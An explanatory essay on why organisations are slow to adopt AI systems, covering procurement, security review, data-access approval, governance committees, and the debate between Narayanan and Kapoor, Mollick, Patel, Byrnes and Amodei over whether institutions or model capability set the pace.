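# Procurement, security review and data access as causes of delay in AI adoption

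## How an organisation approves an AI system

Large organisations rarely let staff use new software as soon as it comes out. First, someone has to choose a supplier and sign a contract, someone else has to check that the product will not expose confidential records, and the people who look after those records have to decide which ones it may open. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as assistants that read documents and draft replies, go through the same steps as other business software, and many organisations have added a committee that reviews only AI.

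The *adoption lag* of an AI system is the time between its release and its routine use in an organisation. Economists also use the term for whole countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated that technologies took an average of 41 years after their invention to reach a country, based on 31 technologies and 139 countries. For one organisation and one product, the lag is weeks, months or a few years.

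Part of the time it takes an organisation to adopt an AI system goes on the *approval steps*. Vendor approval means selecting a supplier, agreeing a contract and authorising the purchase. Security review is the buyer's own check that a product will not expose the buyer's systems or data. Data permissioning means deciding which data an AI system may read or change, and setting access rights to match.

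The lag starts when a model is released, before anyone in the organisation has asked for it. If a model comes out in January and a department first requests it in June, five months pass before the approval process begins. The lag can also continue after the organisation signs the contract, since a company can hold a licence for months while its staff work as they did before.

### One request, from form to routine use

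The claims department of a hypothetical insurer with 5,000 employees wants an AI assistant that can read claims files. The insurer's approval steps combine the published purchasing procedure of GitLab, a software company, with the expectations for insurers set out in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance.

| Who acts | What they settle | What they produce |
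|---|---|---|
| Business sponsor (head of claims) | What the tool is for and which data it needs | Request form with a business case and measures of success |
| IT and systems architects | Whether it fits the existing systems | Technical assessment, based on a questionnaire the supplier fills in |
| Procurement and finance | Which supplier, at what price, from which budget | Call for bids, comparison of bids, budget approval |
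| Legal | Liability, ownership, rights to audit the supplier | Marked-up contract |
| Security | Whether the supplier can keep the files safe | Assessment report, with a notice of any deficiencies |
| Privacy | Whether the supplier may lawfully handle personal data | Privacy assessment and data processing agreement |
| AI committee | Whether this use is acceptable and who answers for it | Written authorisation and monitoring plan |
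| Authorised signatory | Whether to commit the company | Signed contract and purchase order |
| Data owners and IT | Which claims files the assistant may open | Access list and permission settings |

The data named on the request form strongly affects how much checking follows. Under GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management*, a supplier that will see only low-sensitivity data gets security approval with hardly any checking. Online software that takes in data from the two most sensitive classes needs an outside audit, an extra questionnaire and evidence that hired testers have tried to break in. Claims files contain medical reports, bank details and lawyers' letters, so the assistant would almost certainly fall into a strict class. GitLab holds pilots with sensitive data to the same standard as full purchases, and recommends anonymising the data first.

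The approval process also depends on price. GitLab requires no competing bids for purchases below $25,000, but its procurement team runs a formal tender for those above $250,000, typically with five or more bidders. A company-wide assistant for an insurer could easily cost more than $250,000.

Once an organisation has chosen a preferred supplier, it can run several reviews at the same time. At GitLab, the price negotiation, security review and privacy review run alongside the lawyers' work on the contract. But the security team does not start until the supplier has answered a questionnaire and handed over its documents, and the privacy team needs separate forms first.

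One document the security team wants is a *certification*, an outside body's attestation that a supplier meets a security or compliance standard. The usual ones are a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor tests whether a supplier's controls worked over a period of months. A supplier that falls short may still make the sale. GitLab's security team, for example, may reject the supplier, or it may write up the deficiency with a worst-case scenario and pass it to the business owner, who can accept the risk. An owner who does so must justify the choice in writing, commit to a dated plan for fixing the problem, and get approval from their vice-president and the IT department.

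An insurer's lawyers have more contract terms to ask for than a software company's lawyers do. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance suggests terms that let the insurer audit the supplier, or receive an auditor's reports, and that require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. It also suggests a committee drawn from units such as underwriting, claims, actuarial work, compliance and legal. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a medical article, lists what such a committee should put in writing: a formal authorisation, a named accountable owner, a log of versions and changes, and a monitoring protocol.

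After signing the contract, the organisation still has to give the AI system access to its data. At an insurer, the managers responsible for claims data have to decide which files the system may read. They might allow motor claims but exclude injury claims in litigation. IT then has to make the system enforce that decision. Claims handlers can start learning the tool and using it in their daily work only after these steps.

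Organisations arrange these steps differently. An employee of the insurer Empire Life told the software marketplace G2 that the company's systems architects do a preliminary risk and compliance check soon after the business side identifies a need. Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* describes a Californian hospital system where procurement comes first. The supplier answers an extensive questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias. Data scientists and IT staff vet the answers, and the proposal then goes to a committee that includes the chief medical officer and legal counsel.

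UC Davis Health, another Californian hospital system, publishes its intake process in more detail. According to its *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*, before the committee considers a proposal to use an AI model for clinical decisions, the applicant must name an executive sponsor, file an IT request, document the intended workflow and, for most outside products, complete a vendor assessment. The committee's approval does not guarantee that the project will go ahead, because funding, procurement, data sharing and IT support are mostly outside its remit. Nine other bodies may also be involved, including the privacy office and the board that oversees research on human subjects, and UC Davis Health acknowledges that their recommendations may differ.

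The published project most similar to the claims assistant is probably the one in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, where a hospital uses a language model inside patients' records. Lawyers, cybersecurity staff and clinicians helped design the controls. Because the ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, it could go into live use without a formal clinical trial protocol. The medical directors jointly authorised it.

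*AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on work with six American health systems and found that committees often return to the developer with new questions. They may also recommend a pilot and then assess the tool again. In some systems the person paying for the tool made the final decision, and in others the review group or the executives did, so a committee's approval does not always mean that the tool can go ahead.

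### What the reviews guard against

The reviews that delay adoption also help protect the organisation. GitLab's security team lists data breaches, unauthorised disclosure, and the corruption or loss of data among the risks it checks for, and its procurement team adds fraud, a supplier's financial collapse and breaches of law. Procurement also aims to get a better price. Some risks are specific to AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that suppliers do not report certain risks, including the leakage of training data, and urges hospitals to investigate for themselves.

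An insurer's AI assistant that misreads a policy exclusion may lead a claims handler to refuse a customer's valid claim. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance holds insurers to the same legal standards whether a person or a purchased system shaped the decision. Its examiners may ask for records of the checks an insurer made before it acquired a product.

Wisconsin's bulletin closely follows a model text from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body that brings together state insurance regulators. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* counted 24 states that had adopted the text since the end of 2023. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes a 2026 pilot of a common tool for examining insurers' AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported in August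 that regulators were looking at who inside an insurer can approve a model. Insurers therefore need some of the paperwork for regulators, and an insurer that dropped it to save time would have nothing to show them.

These are only the stated aims. An organisation can require a long questionnaire without anyone reading the answers carefully, so some of the delay may not protect anyone.

### Delay that has other causes

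Many things besides approval can keep an AI system out of use. It may cost too much, or nobody may have found a use for it. Staff also need training. Fink and colleagues point out that businesses may have to reorganise their operations before a new technology pays off, and that even clearly superior technologies can spread slowly. At the insurer, someone has to decide who checks the assistant's summaries and what happens to the people who used to write them.

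Surveys give a rough idea of how common each obstacle is. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for firms with ten or more employees that had considered AI. Of these firms, 70.31% cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences and 52.72% cited data protection. Only 17.79% said AI was of no use to them. AI World adds that 38.4% found it too expensive. The percentages are much lower when the base is all businesses. Euronews (2026) reports that 7.95% cited data protection worries, and that among firms with more than 250 employees, 10.32% cited a lack of expertise and 5.51% cited cost.

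These answers make it hard to tell how much approval slows adoption. A firm worried about law or privacy may never submit a request to its legal and privacy reviewers, in which case no approval step has delayed it. G2 addressed the question more directly in 249 interviews with business professionals. It classed 37% of them as describing adoption slowed by bureaucratic approvals, 35% as describing adoption held back by the need to prove value, train people or educate stakeholders, and 28% as describing fairly fast or moderately governed adoption. The categories add up to 100%, so each interview counts once, although a single project can easily face both kinds of delay. G2 also picked people with direct experience of AI adoption and governance, who may notice approvals more than most employees do.

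Unreliable output can delay adoption before or after approval. If the AI committee finds that the assistant misreads exclusions, approval stalls, and if claims handlers discover the fault after approval, they will not use the assistant. Sorting delays by the department where they occur will not separate these two cases, so a different test is needed.

### Would a better model move the date?

*Capability-independent lag* is delay in reaching routine use that a better AI model would not shorten if the institution stayed the same.

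"Better" here means more accurate and dependable at the same job, from the same supplier, on the same terms and with the same files. A model that had to run in a different data centre would be a different purchase. "Unchanged" covers the rules, the number of reviewers, the meeting calendar and the powers of sign-off. People's reactions to the model can vary, since they are part of how a model has effects. The better model also has to be there from the start. At UC Davis Health, replacing an approved model sends the sponsor back to the committee, so a swap halfway through would itself cause delay.

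A tender deadline is a simple example of a delay that does not depend on how capable the model is. If the insurer's purchasing rules give bidders thirty days to reply, a better model in one of the bids does not shorten the wait.

A more accurate model could shorten a review that drags on because people fear wrong answers. If the committee tried the assistant on two hundred old claims and found eleven bad summaries, it might order another round of tests, where a better model might have passed on the first try. The UC Davis committee, for example, considers whether a model is "reasonably accurate for what it is trying to predict". But the effect depends on what the reviewers measure. GitLab's security checks mostly concern the supplier, such as whether it has had an outside audit and whether staff can log in through the company's own system, so a more accurate model from the same supplier would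 get much the same answers.

A chief executive's enthusiasm can also shorten a review. Suppose she sees a demonstration of an assistant, decides that every month without it costs money, and calls the head of security to hurry the review. If she would not have called about a weaker model, the time saved was not capability-independent by the test, even though an executive moved the date, because the better model created the demand. Existing rules may already allow for this. GitLab lets staff request an urgent review if they can show a specific, quantifiable business loss from waiting (a supplier's impatience does not count), and a more useful product makes such a loss easier to show.

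In a memorandum of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026) told its chief AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The secretary gave the speed of progress in AI models as a reason, which is an example of the demand effect. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the barriers the secretary had in mind included data sharing, testing, contracting and the authority to operate, the military's formal permission to run a system.

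Waiving a rule changes the institution, so if a date moves because of a waiver, the change cannot be attributed to the model alone, even if the model prompted the waiver. The board cannot waive a statute. Thirty days is a target, and the department may not meet it.

### Four kinds of time

An approval that takes three months involves less than three months of work. The elapsed time falls into four kinds, each with different remedies.

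*Working time* is the hours someone spends actively working on an approval, such as reading an audit report or marking up a contract. Some published estimates cover only working time. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) gives times for a related task, drafting a hospital's AI policy. The institute explains that these times reflect one reviewer going through each section and leave out gathering information, scheduling people, internal review cycles and leadership approval. It tells hospitals not to treat the figures as a project timeline.

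*Queue time* is the time a request spends waiting for a reviewer or a meeting. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the committee meets once a month, so a request that just misses a meeting waits about a month for the next unless the chairs call an extra one. Requests also wait at the supplier. If a security questionnaire sits in a supplier's inbox for a week before someone spends an afternoon answering it, the week is queue time and the afternoon is working time. GitLab measures its security review only from when the answers come back, so its published target excludes that week.

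A *fixed period* is a minimum wait set by a rule. The tender deadline is one example. Another is the trial at Michigan Medicine, where a new model that the committee wants to validate runs in the background for six months, however good it is, before the committee decides whether clinicians may use it.

*Decision time* is the time after the facts are in when the parties are still bargaining or the accountable person has not signed. Michigan Medicine's committee requires at least six of its nine voting departments to be present and a unanimous vote of the members present, so one unconvinced member can delay a proposal that everyone has read and understood. An AI manager at Google told G2 about a simpler requirement, a named owner "who's willing to stand behind the system". Finding that person can take a while even after reviewers have no more questions. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the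 wait for review, but it would not find an owner or shorten a six-month trial.

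## The case that institutions set the pace

Michigan Medicine's six-month background trial takes six months whichever model is on trial. On one view, most of the delay in adopting AI is like that: organisations decide how fast AI spreads, and the quality of the models has little to do with it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory builds it.
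2. In an organisation, a new AI system comes into use only after people have taken certain steps, such as approving it, retraining staff and changing how the work is done.
3. A better model does not shorten those steps.
4. Better models alone therefore do not speed up adoption.

The conclusion follows only if the steps cover everything between release and routine use. Suppose the insurer takes seven months to approve its claims assistant, and the claims handlers take another five to trust it. If they came to trust a better model in two months, the insurer would finish three months sooner, even though approval took just as long. So a defender of the argument has to hold that retraining and reorganisation, as well as approval, are slow for any model, as its best-known defenders do.

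### Four stages from laboratory to workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, made the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They separate four stages. The examples and obstacles below come from Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title.

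| Stage | What happens | Example from programming | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Capable models are not always reliable |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps | Learning takes time, and safety is a worry |
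| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and norms change to suit | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and left the rest of the factory alone, which gained them little. Hardly any benefit appeared in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which they would have had to do even with a better generator.

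Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered misreadings of their essay in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Some readers had warmed to the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their forecast had never depended on models ceasing to improve. They expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, because many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external to those systems". By the same reasoning, a new breakthrough should not count against their forecast. Their core thesis is that a long causal chain connects a new capability to its effects on society, which they called a very weak claim. It is hard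 to dispute, but it does not establish how long any particular link takes.

The guide also distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. This is good evidence that access differs from use, but weaker evidence that institutions cause the delay, because many of those users were individuals who didn't need a purchasing department's approval. Use of the thinking models also rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so changing the product was enough to increase use.

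By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the last stage "adaptation". In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

### How much of this concerns purchasing and security

Very little of it does. The 2025 essay names two main brakes on adoption, safety and organisational change.

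On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk or insurance risk, most of which still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason, they argue, is that complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet. Their example is a sepsis-detection tool from Epic, a medical records company, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

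Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "procurement" in a passage about keeping dangerous materials from people who want to make bioweapons. They do mention that organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, but their point is that this slows the companies' learning. They recommend access controls to keep AI systems in check but don't discuss how long these take to set up. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarises the argument and names three obstacles: building products, changing workflows and navigating regulation.

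Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is therefore about reorganising work across an economy. Whether a company's approval process takes three weeks or a year would not make much difference to that forecast, so citing them as evidence that procurement holds AI back would be a mistake. Their argument applies most directly to safety approvals, since a hospital committee that tests a model before doctors may use it is applying the kind of limit they describe.

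### The IT department

Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at the Wharton School, points more directly to the IT department. In *The IT department* (2026), an Economist article subtitled "Where AI goes to die", he objects to companies that treat AI like any other business software, set performance targets for it and hand it to IT. According to the news site Hvylya's summary, he argues that IT staff do essential work, but their job is to minimise risk, while AI calls for experiments and a tolerance for failure. He calls giving IT sole control a category error. He told UNLEASH, in *If you're not delegating work to AI, you're not experimenting hard enough* (2026), that treating AI like an IT product is among the worst mistakes a company can make.

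Much of this complaint is about what happens to AI under IT's control, not about delays in getting it. Mollick expects staff with a weekly usage target to produce "workslop", such as memos nobody needs. That could happen even if the IT department approved an assistant in a week.

A reviewer's caution may also be a response to incentives. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) cites the economist Douglass North, who saw institutions as the rules and incentives that shape behaviour. It argues that a technology's spread depends on changing those as well as on what organisations can do. If the insurer's head of security will be blamed for a leak and get no credit for faster claims, refusing is sensible for her, even if it is bad for the insurer.

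### What sellers report

People who sell to large firms mostly agree that the obstacle lies with the customer. In spring 2026, Box, which sells document storage and access controls, commissioned a survey of 1,640 IT decision-makers in four countries. According to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise content emerges as agentic AI bottleneck, report says* (2026), 83% of the organisations said they were running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of those using or trying out agents, only 36% had connected them to trusted internal content across many uses. 34% had formal standards for agents' access to company data. Box's *Control* (2026), a chapter of the resulting report, concludes that the challenge in 2026 is organisational capability, not model capability.

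Box would profit if customers believed this. The survey also cannot show why firms left their agents unconnected. Some may have needed to sort out permissions first, while others may have looked at what the agents did and decided not to trust them with more.

After meeting 20 corporate AI and IT leaders, Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, said that governance and cost may slow adoption (*Aaron Levie on what enterprise AI adoption actually looks like*, 2026). In Constellation Research's *CIOs see AI agents as journey, token budgets a concern*, he describes customers who want the gains from AI but whose data sits in an old system on their own premises. A better model would not move that data. Box sells storage for it, so Levie has a commercial interest in raising the problem.

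Karim Lakhani, Jared Spataro and Jen Stave made a similar diagnosis in the Harvard Business Review in March 2026. Spataro is an executive at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to businesses. A summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes the problem as more a test of leadership than a technical challenge, and refers to the immense potential of technology that executives "have already purchased". Faster procurement would not help companies that have already bought the technology.

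AI companies have also acted on this diagnosis. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, describes AI companies sending out engineers and working with consultancies to redesign customers' workflows. This is probably better evidence than a seller's survey, because the companies have to commit staff to it. But Narayanan and Kapur argue that such work also makes customers less likely to leave, which gives the companies another motive.

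### Safeguard or management failure

Narayanan and Kapoor partly welcome the delay. In the 2025 essay they argue that an AI system has to prove itself on less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A system that took instructions too literally would fail those early tests. They regard this gradual testing as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, and as one reason to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

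They blame haste and poor testing for New York City's release of a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But they also think government is too cautious, and borrow the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's phrase "procedure fetish" to describe the problem. While agencies hesitate, people with questions about taxes and welfare ask commercial chatbots, which are less accountable.

Mollick considers the caution a management failure, because executives chose to put a risk-averse department in charge and could choose otherwise. Some of the disagreement disappears when uses are separated by how much harm a mistake would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard matters most when the harm would be serious, as when an assistant recommends refusing an injury claim, while Mollick's experiments make most sense for tasks like drafting an internal note, where a mistake would do little harm.

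A tool that reads confidential files but makes no decisions is the hard case. Nearly half the organisations in Box's survey had experienced an AI-related data exposure, so IT departments have reason to worry, though the figure doesn't show how serious the exposures were.

Delay protects people only if someone uses the time to run the right test. Epic's sepsis tool had passed its internal validation. A background trial like Michigan Medicine's, run on a hospital's own patients, would have been much more likely to expose the fault than another few months of paperwork.

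### Objections to the premises

**Effects come only with use.** A laboratory can benefit from a model before any customer sees it, above all by using it to build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still face bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

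Criminals are another exception. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI, and they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders instead. The premise is easiest to defend when limited to economic effects in ordinary organisations.

Organisations adopt AI through steps such as procurement and security review, which employees often skip. According to Hvylya's *Employees hide AI use from managers, creating an information gap*, Mollick describes staff who conceal their use of AI because they fear punishment for using unapproved tools or doubt that they will share in the gains. Some work much less and keep quiet about it. Someone who thinks institutions set the pace can answer that hidden use is not yet adoption by the organisation, because managers cannot plan around use they cannot see. A claims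 handler can paste a letter into a chatbot, but an assistant that searches every claims file needs someone to grant it access.

Whole companies may skip steps too. Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life*, suggests that nimble start-ups, or firms that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might out-compete cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence against this comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed conservatively, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the cause. But these are a few companies in an industry where errors can kill people in public. A small marketing firm that skips a security review takes a much smaller risk, so their evidence does little to rebut Newman's suggestion for ordinary office software.

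The premise most open to doubt is that a better model does not shorten the steps. Narayanan himself reports that reliability is the concern people cite most, and a more reliable model can shorten a review held up by fear of wrong answers.

His team measured reliability separately from accuracy, looking at whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways people can undo. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That could explain why more capable models have not brought much faster adoption so far. But it does not support the premise, because any delay that a more dependable model would remove depends on capability.

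Newman also raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, so that a company would not have to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the real bottlenecks are often regulation and other outside constraints, which a more adaptable model would not remove.

Better models might even slow adoption. According to the Peregian Digital Hub's summary, *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI in 2026* (2026), Levie says that faster breakthroughs delay adoption because they cause obsolescence. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist AI "digital workers" more than any other product, partly because a firm that came to depend on one would find it very hard to remove.

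The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes more of the delay to what models still cannot do, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position in between. The general argument does not show who is right about how long the steps take, and the answer may well differ between a contract negotiation and a safety test.

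## The case that missing capability is the cause, and a middle view

Some people who follow AI closely think that slow institutions are mostly an excuse for how little value firms outside software have got from AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the models can't do most of what firms would pay for. He calls the common explanation, that technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", slang for a comforting story.

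### The hiring comparison

Patel's main argument is that an AI as able as a human worker should be easier to take on than a new employee. Companies hire near-strangers all the time, even though a bad hire is expensive and hard to spot in an interview. The AI could read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Once the firm had vetted one copy, the firm could start another without an interview. Patel concludes that no such AI exists, because firms would otherwise be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

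That conclusion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Patel defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Nearly everyone would agree that AI had not reached this level when he wrote. But the insurer's claims assistant is meant to help claims handlers, and it could be well worth having even if it falls far short of AGI. We can't tell from the hiring argument how quickly firms adopt such a tool.

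Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. In an earlier essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to tidy up transcripts for his podcast and pick out clips to post. He rated the results five out of ten. A model would improve during a session if he corrected it, but it didn't retain the correction in the next session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. His human editors, meanwhile, kept getting better. He concluded that stodgy management was not what kept large companies from transforming their work with AI.

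The podcast is useful evidence because Patel needed hardly any approval to try AI tools and badly wanted them to work, yet he still hired people. However, this is only one man's experience, and better models have since replaced the ones he used. By February 2026 he thought models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, though he was still paying people to do it.

His argument also changes what counts as institutional delay. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because no laboratory will build a separate training process for every small task that depends on how it prepares its slides. In his view, laboratories need workers who can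 learn such tasks from a few words of feedback.

If Patel is right, much of the work that firms call "integration" exists because the model can't do it itself. A company might spend six months fitting an assistant to its procedures. If a model that learned better would have taken two weeks, missing capability caused most of the delay, even though it looks like slow management.

### Byrnes's skilled immigrant

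Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI, to support his argument. In response to people who expect slow integration, Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy "immediately". He argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do to manage it.

Byrnes explains the reasoning in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by contrasting three expectations. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do research and development to fit AI to each new use, such as industrial design. Many people who work on language models agree that this is true today but expect other AIs to take over the work. Byrnes thinks that eventually nobody will need to do it. He points out that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out.

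This parallel is about learning a job, which is separate from getting permission to do it. Skilled immigrants often wait a long time for that permission. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that wants more skilled immigration, says in *Exceptional by Design* (2025) that even simple US immigration paperwork can take years. It also complains that the H-1B visa programme for skilled workers fails to favour the most skilled and highest-earning applicants, and that the current system makes starting a business prohibitively difficult. An excellent engineer can therefore wait as long as an average one, much as a more capable AI model is subject to the same tender deadline as a weaker one.

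Byrnes could reply that he means immigrants who already have the right to work. That would make the comparison fairer, but the equivalent AI system would be one that had already been approved.

He is also writing about AGI, which he says in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) does not exist yet. He defines it there as a system that can do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that language models will never reach that point and that a different kind of AI will, probably in 5 to 25 years. The immigrant parallel therefore can't explain why an insurer takes months to approve a language model now.

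In the comments on the LessWrong version of the economics post, Byrnes answers a sceptical reader by asking what happens to an economy when its population grows through births or immigration. He then suggests replacing "humans" with "AGIs" in the reader's answer. He thinks of AGI as extra people, but a purchasing department would probably still think of it as something bought from a supplier.

### What a new employee has that an AI supplier lacks

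Suppose the insurer is choosing between a new claims handler and its AI assistant. The handler signs a standard employment contract, and employment law covers much of what the contract leaves out. For the AI assistant, the insurer's lawyers have to agree with the supplier on what happens to the claims files and whether the insurer may audit the supplier. Most of this difference seems to come from unfamiliarity. After several such contracts, the insurer's lawyers will know which terms they can accept, and suppliers will know which terms insurers ask for.

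Before the handler starts, the insurer checks their references and perhaps their criminal record. A certification does a similar job for the supplier, but it covers how the supplier protects data and is little evidence of whether the model can interpret a policy exclusion correctly. The insurer can test that more easily with an AI than with a job applicant, because it could run the assistant on two hundred old claims overnight but can't ask an applicant to work through them before the interview. The insurer may not yet know what score is good enough, but it can learn that from experience.

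Access to data is harder. A new handler gets the same access as the other handlers, through a role set up years ago that doesn't cover the whole shared drive. Patel's AI, which reads everything in minutes, needs permissions that hardly any employee has. A person's slowness also limits the damage, since a handler who opens thirty files a day can't leak fifty thousand in a week. The insurer could give the assistant the same narrow role as a handler, and security staff would probably approve that sooner. But the assistant would then lose some of the advantage that was supposed to make it easier to take on than a person. This part of the gap seems likely to last, however familiar AI becomes.

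A handler is also personally liable in a way that a model is not, since she can lose her job and go to prison for selling customers' details. The insurer may be able to sue the model's supplier, if the contract allows it, and for a large loss the supplier may be a better target than a clerk because it has money and a reputation to protect. Courts and legislatures could eventually settle who pays when an AI system makes a mistake, which would leave less to negotiate, but the insurer would still need one of its own managers to answer for the assistant's work.

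One review can cover a thousand copies of a model, so each unit of work needs less review, but every copy has the same faults. A claims handler who misreads an exclusion might refuse a few valid claims before her supervisor notices, while a model with the same misunderstanding could refuse them across the whole department. The insurer therefore has good reason to check one model much more thoroughly than one recruit.

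Learning on the job, the ability Patel most wants, would create another difficulty, because the model would gradually change from the one the reviewers had vetted. Patel passes on Beren Millidge's suggestion that AI agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a shared central model. An insurer would then want to know whether lessons from its claims files were going to its competitors. Employees also change over the years and take what they know to rival firms, but companies have long experience of dealing with that.

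An outsourcing firm may be a closer human comparison. If the insurer hired forty extra claims handlers through a contractor, they would be fully able to do the work, but the insurer would still negotiate a contract, check the contractor's security and decide which files the staff could open. Human-level ability would not remove these steps, because they come with buying from another company.

Still, companies outsource a great deal of work. The approval process delays capable outside labour but doesn't keep it out for decades, so much of Patel's argument holds. If approval takes months, it can't be the main reason firms aren't spending trillions of dollars on AI workers.

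### What the revenue figures show

Patel cites the AI laboratories' income as evidence that the models fall short. In December 2025 he described it as "4 orders of magnitude off", or about ten thousand times smaller than the pay of knowledge workers, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year.

The gap was already smaller than a factor of 10,000. In February 2026 Patel put total human wages at more than $50 trillion a year. In the same conversation Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that the company had added another few billion in January 2026. Total wages were about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at $10 billion, and including other laboratories' revenue would reduce that ratio.

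Revenue growth is more informative than the level of revenue. Revenue would be low if the models were weak, but also if they were good and customers were slow to approve them. Tenfold growth each year is harder to explain if institutions are slowing AI adoption, since purchasing rules can hardly have loosened that fast. Better models and products are a more likely cause, which fits Patel's view that spending follows capability. The growth also suggests that the shortage he pointed to may not last. Amodei expects growth to slow somewhat, and Patel himself forecast revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, with much knowledge work still not automated.

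Revenue is a rough guide. Some of it comes from individual developers and young start-ups, which have few approval steps. It also depends on price. Patel reasons from what firms would pay for a human-level worker, but he expects competition between laboratories to stay fierce, which pushes prices down. An AI that did $100 worth of work might sell for $2, so even very capable AI could bring in much less than the wages it replaced.

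### Amodei's answer

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel repeated his "cope" argument, and Amodei replied that the delay is real and does not come only from the models' limits. He said that the models' capabilities are growing fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast, but somewhat behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

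His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software. Although a developer can set it up very easily, a large company that sells food adopts such products many months after individual enthusiasts and start-ups do. At the large company, lawyers have to clear the product, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and somebody has to give all the staff access. The company's leaders have to be convinced that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain it to people two levels below them, who have to plan how 3,000 developers will get the tool.

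Some of the work comes even later. Amodei mentioned that a customer must change security permissions before the tool works, and that somebody has to rewrite old checking software. He said the model can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to, which takes time.

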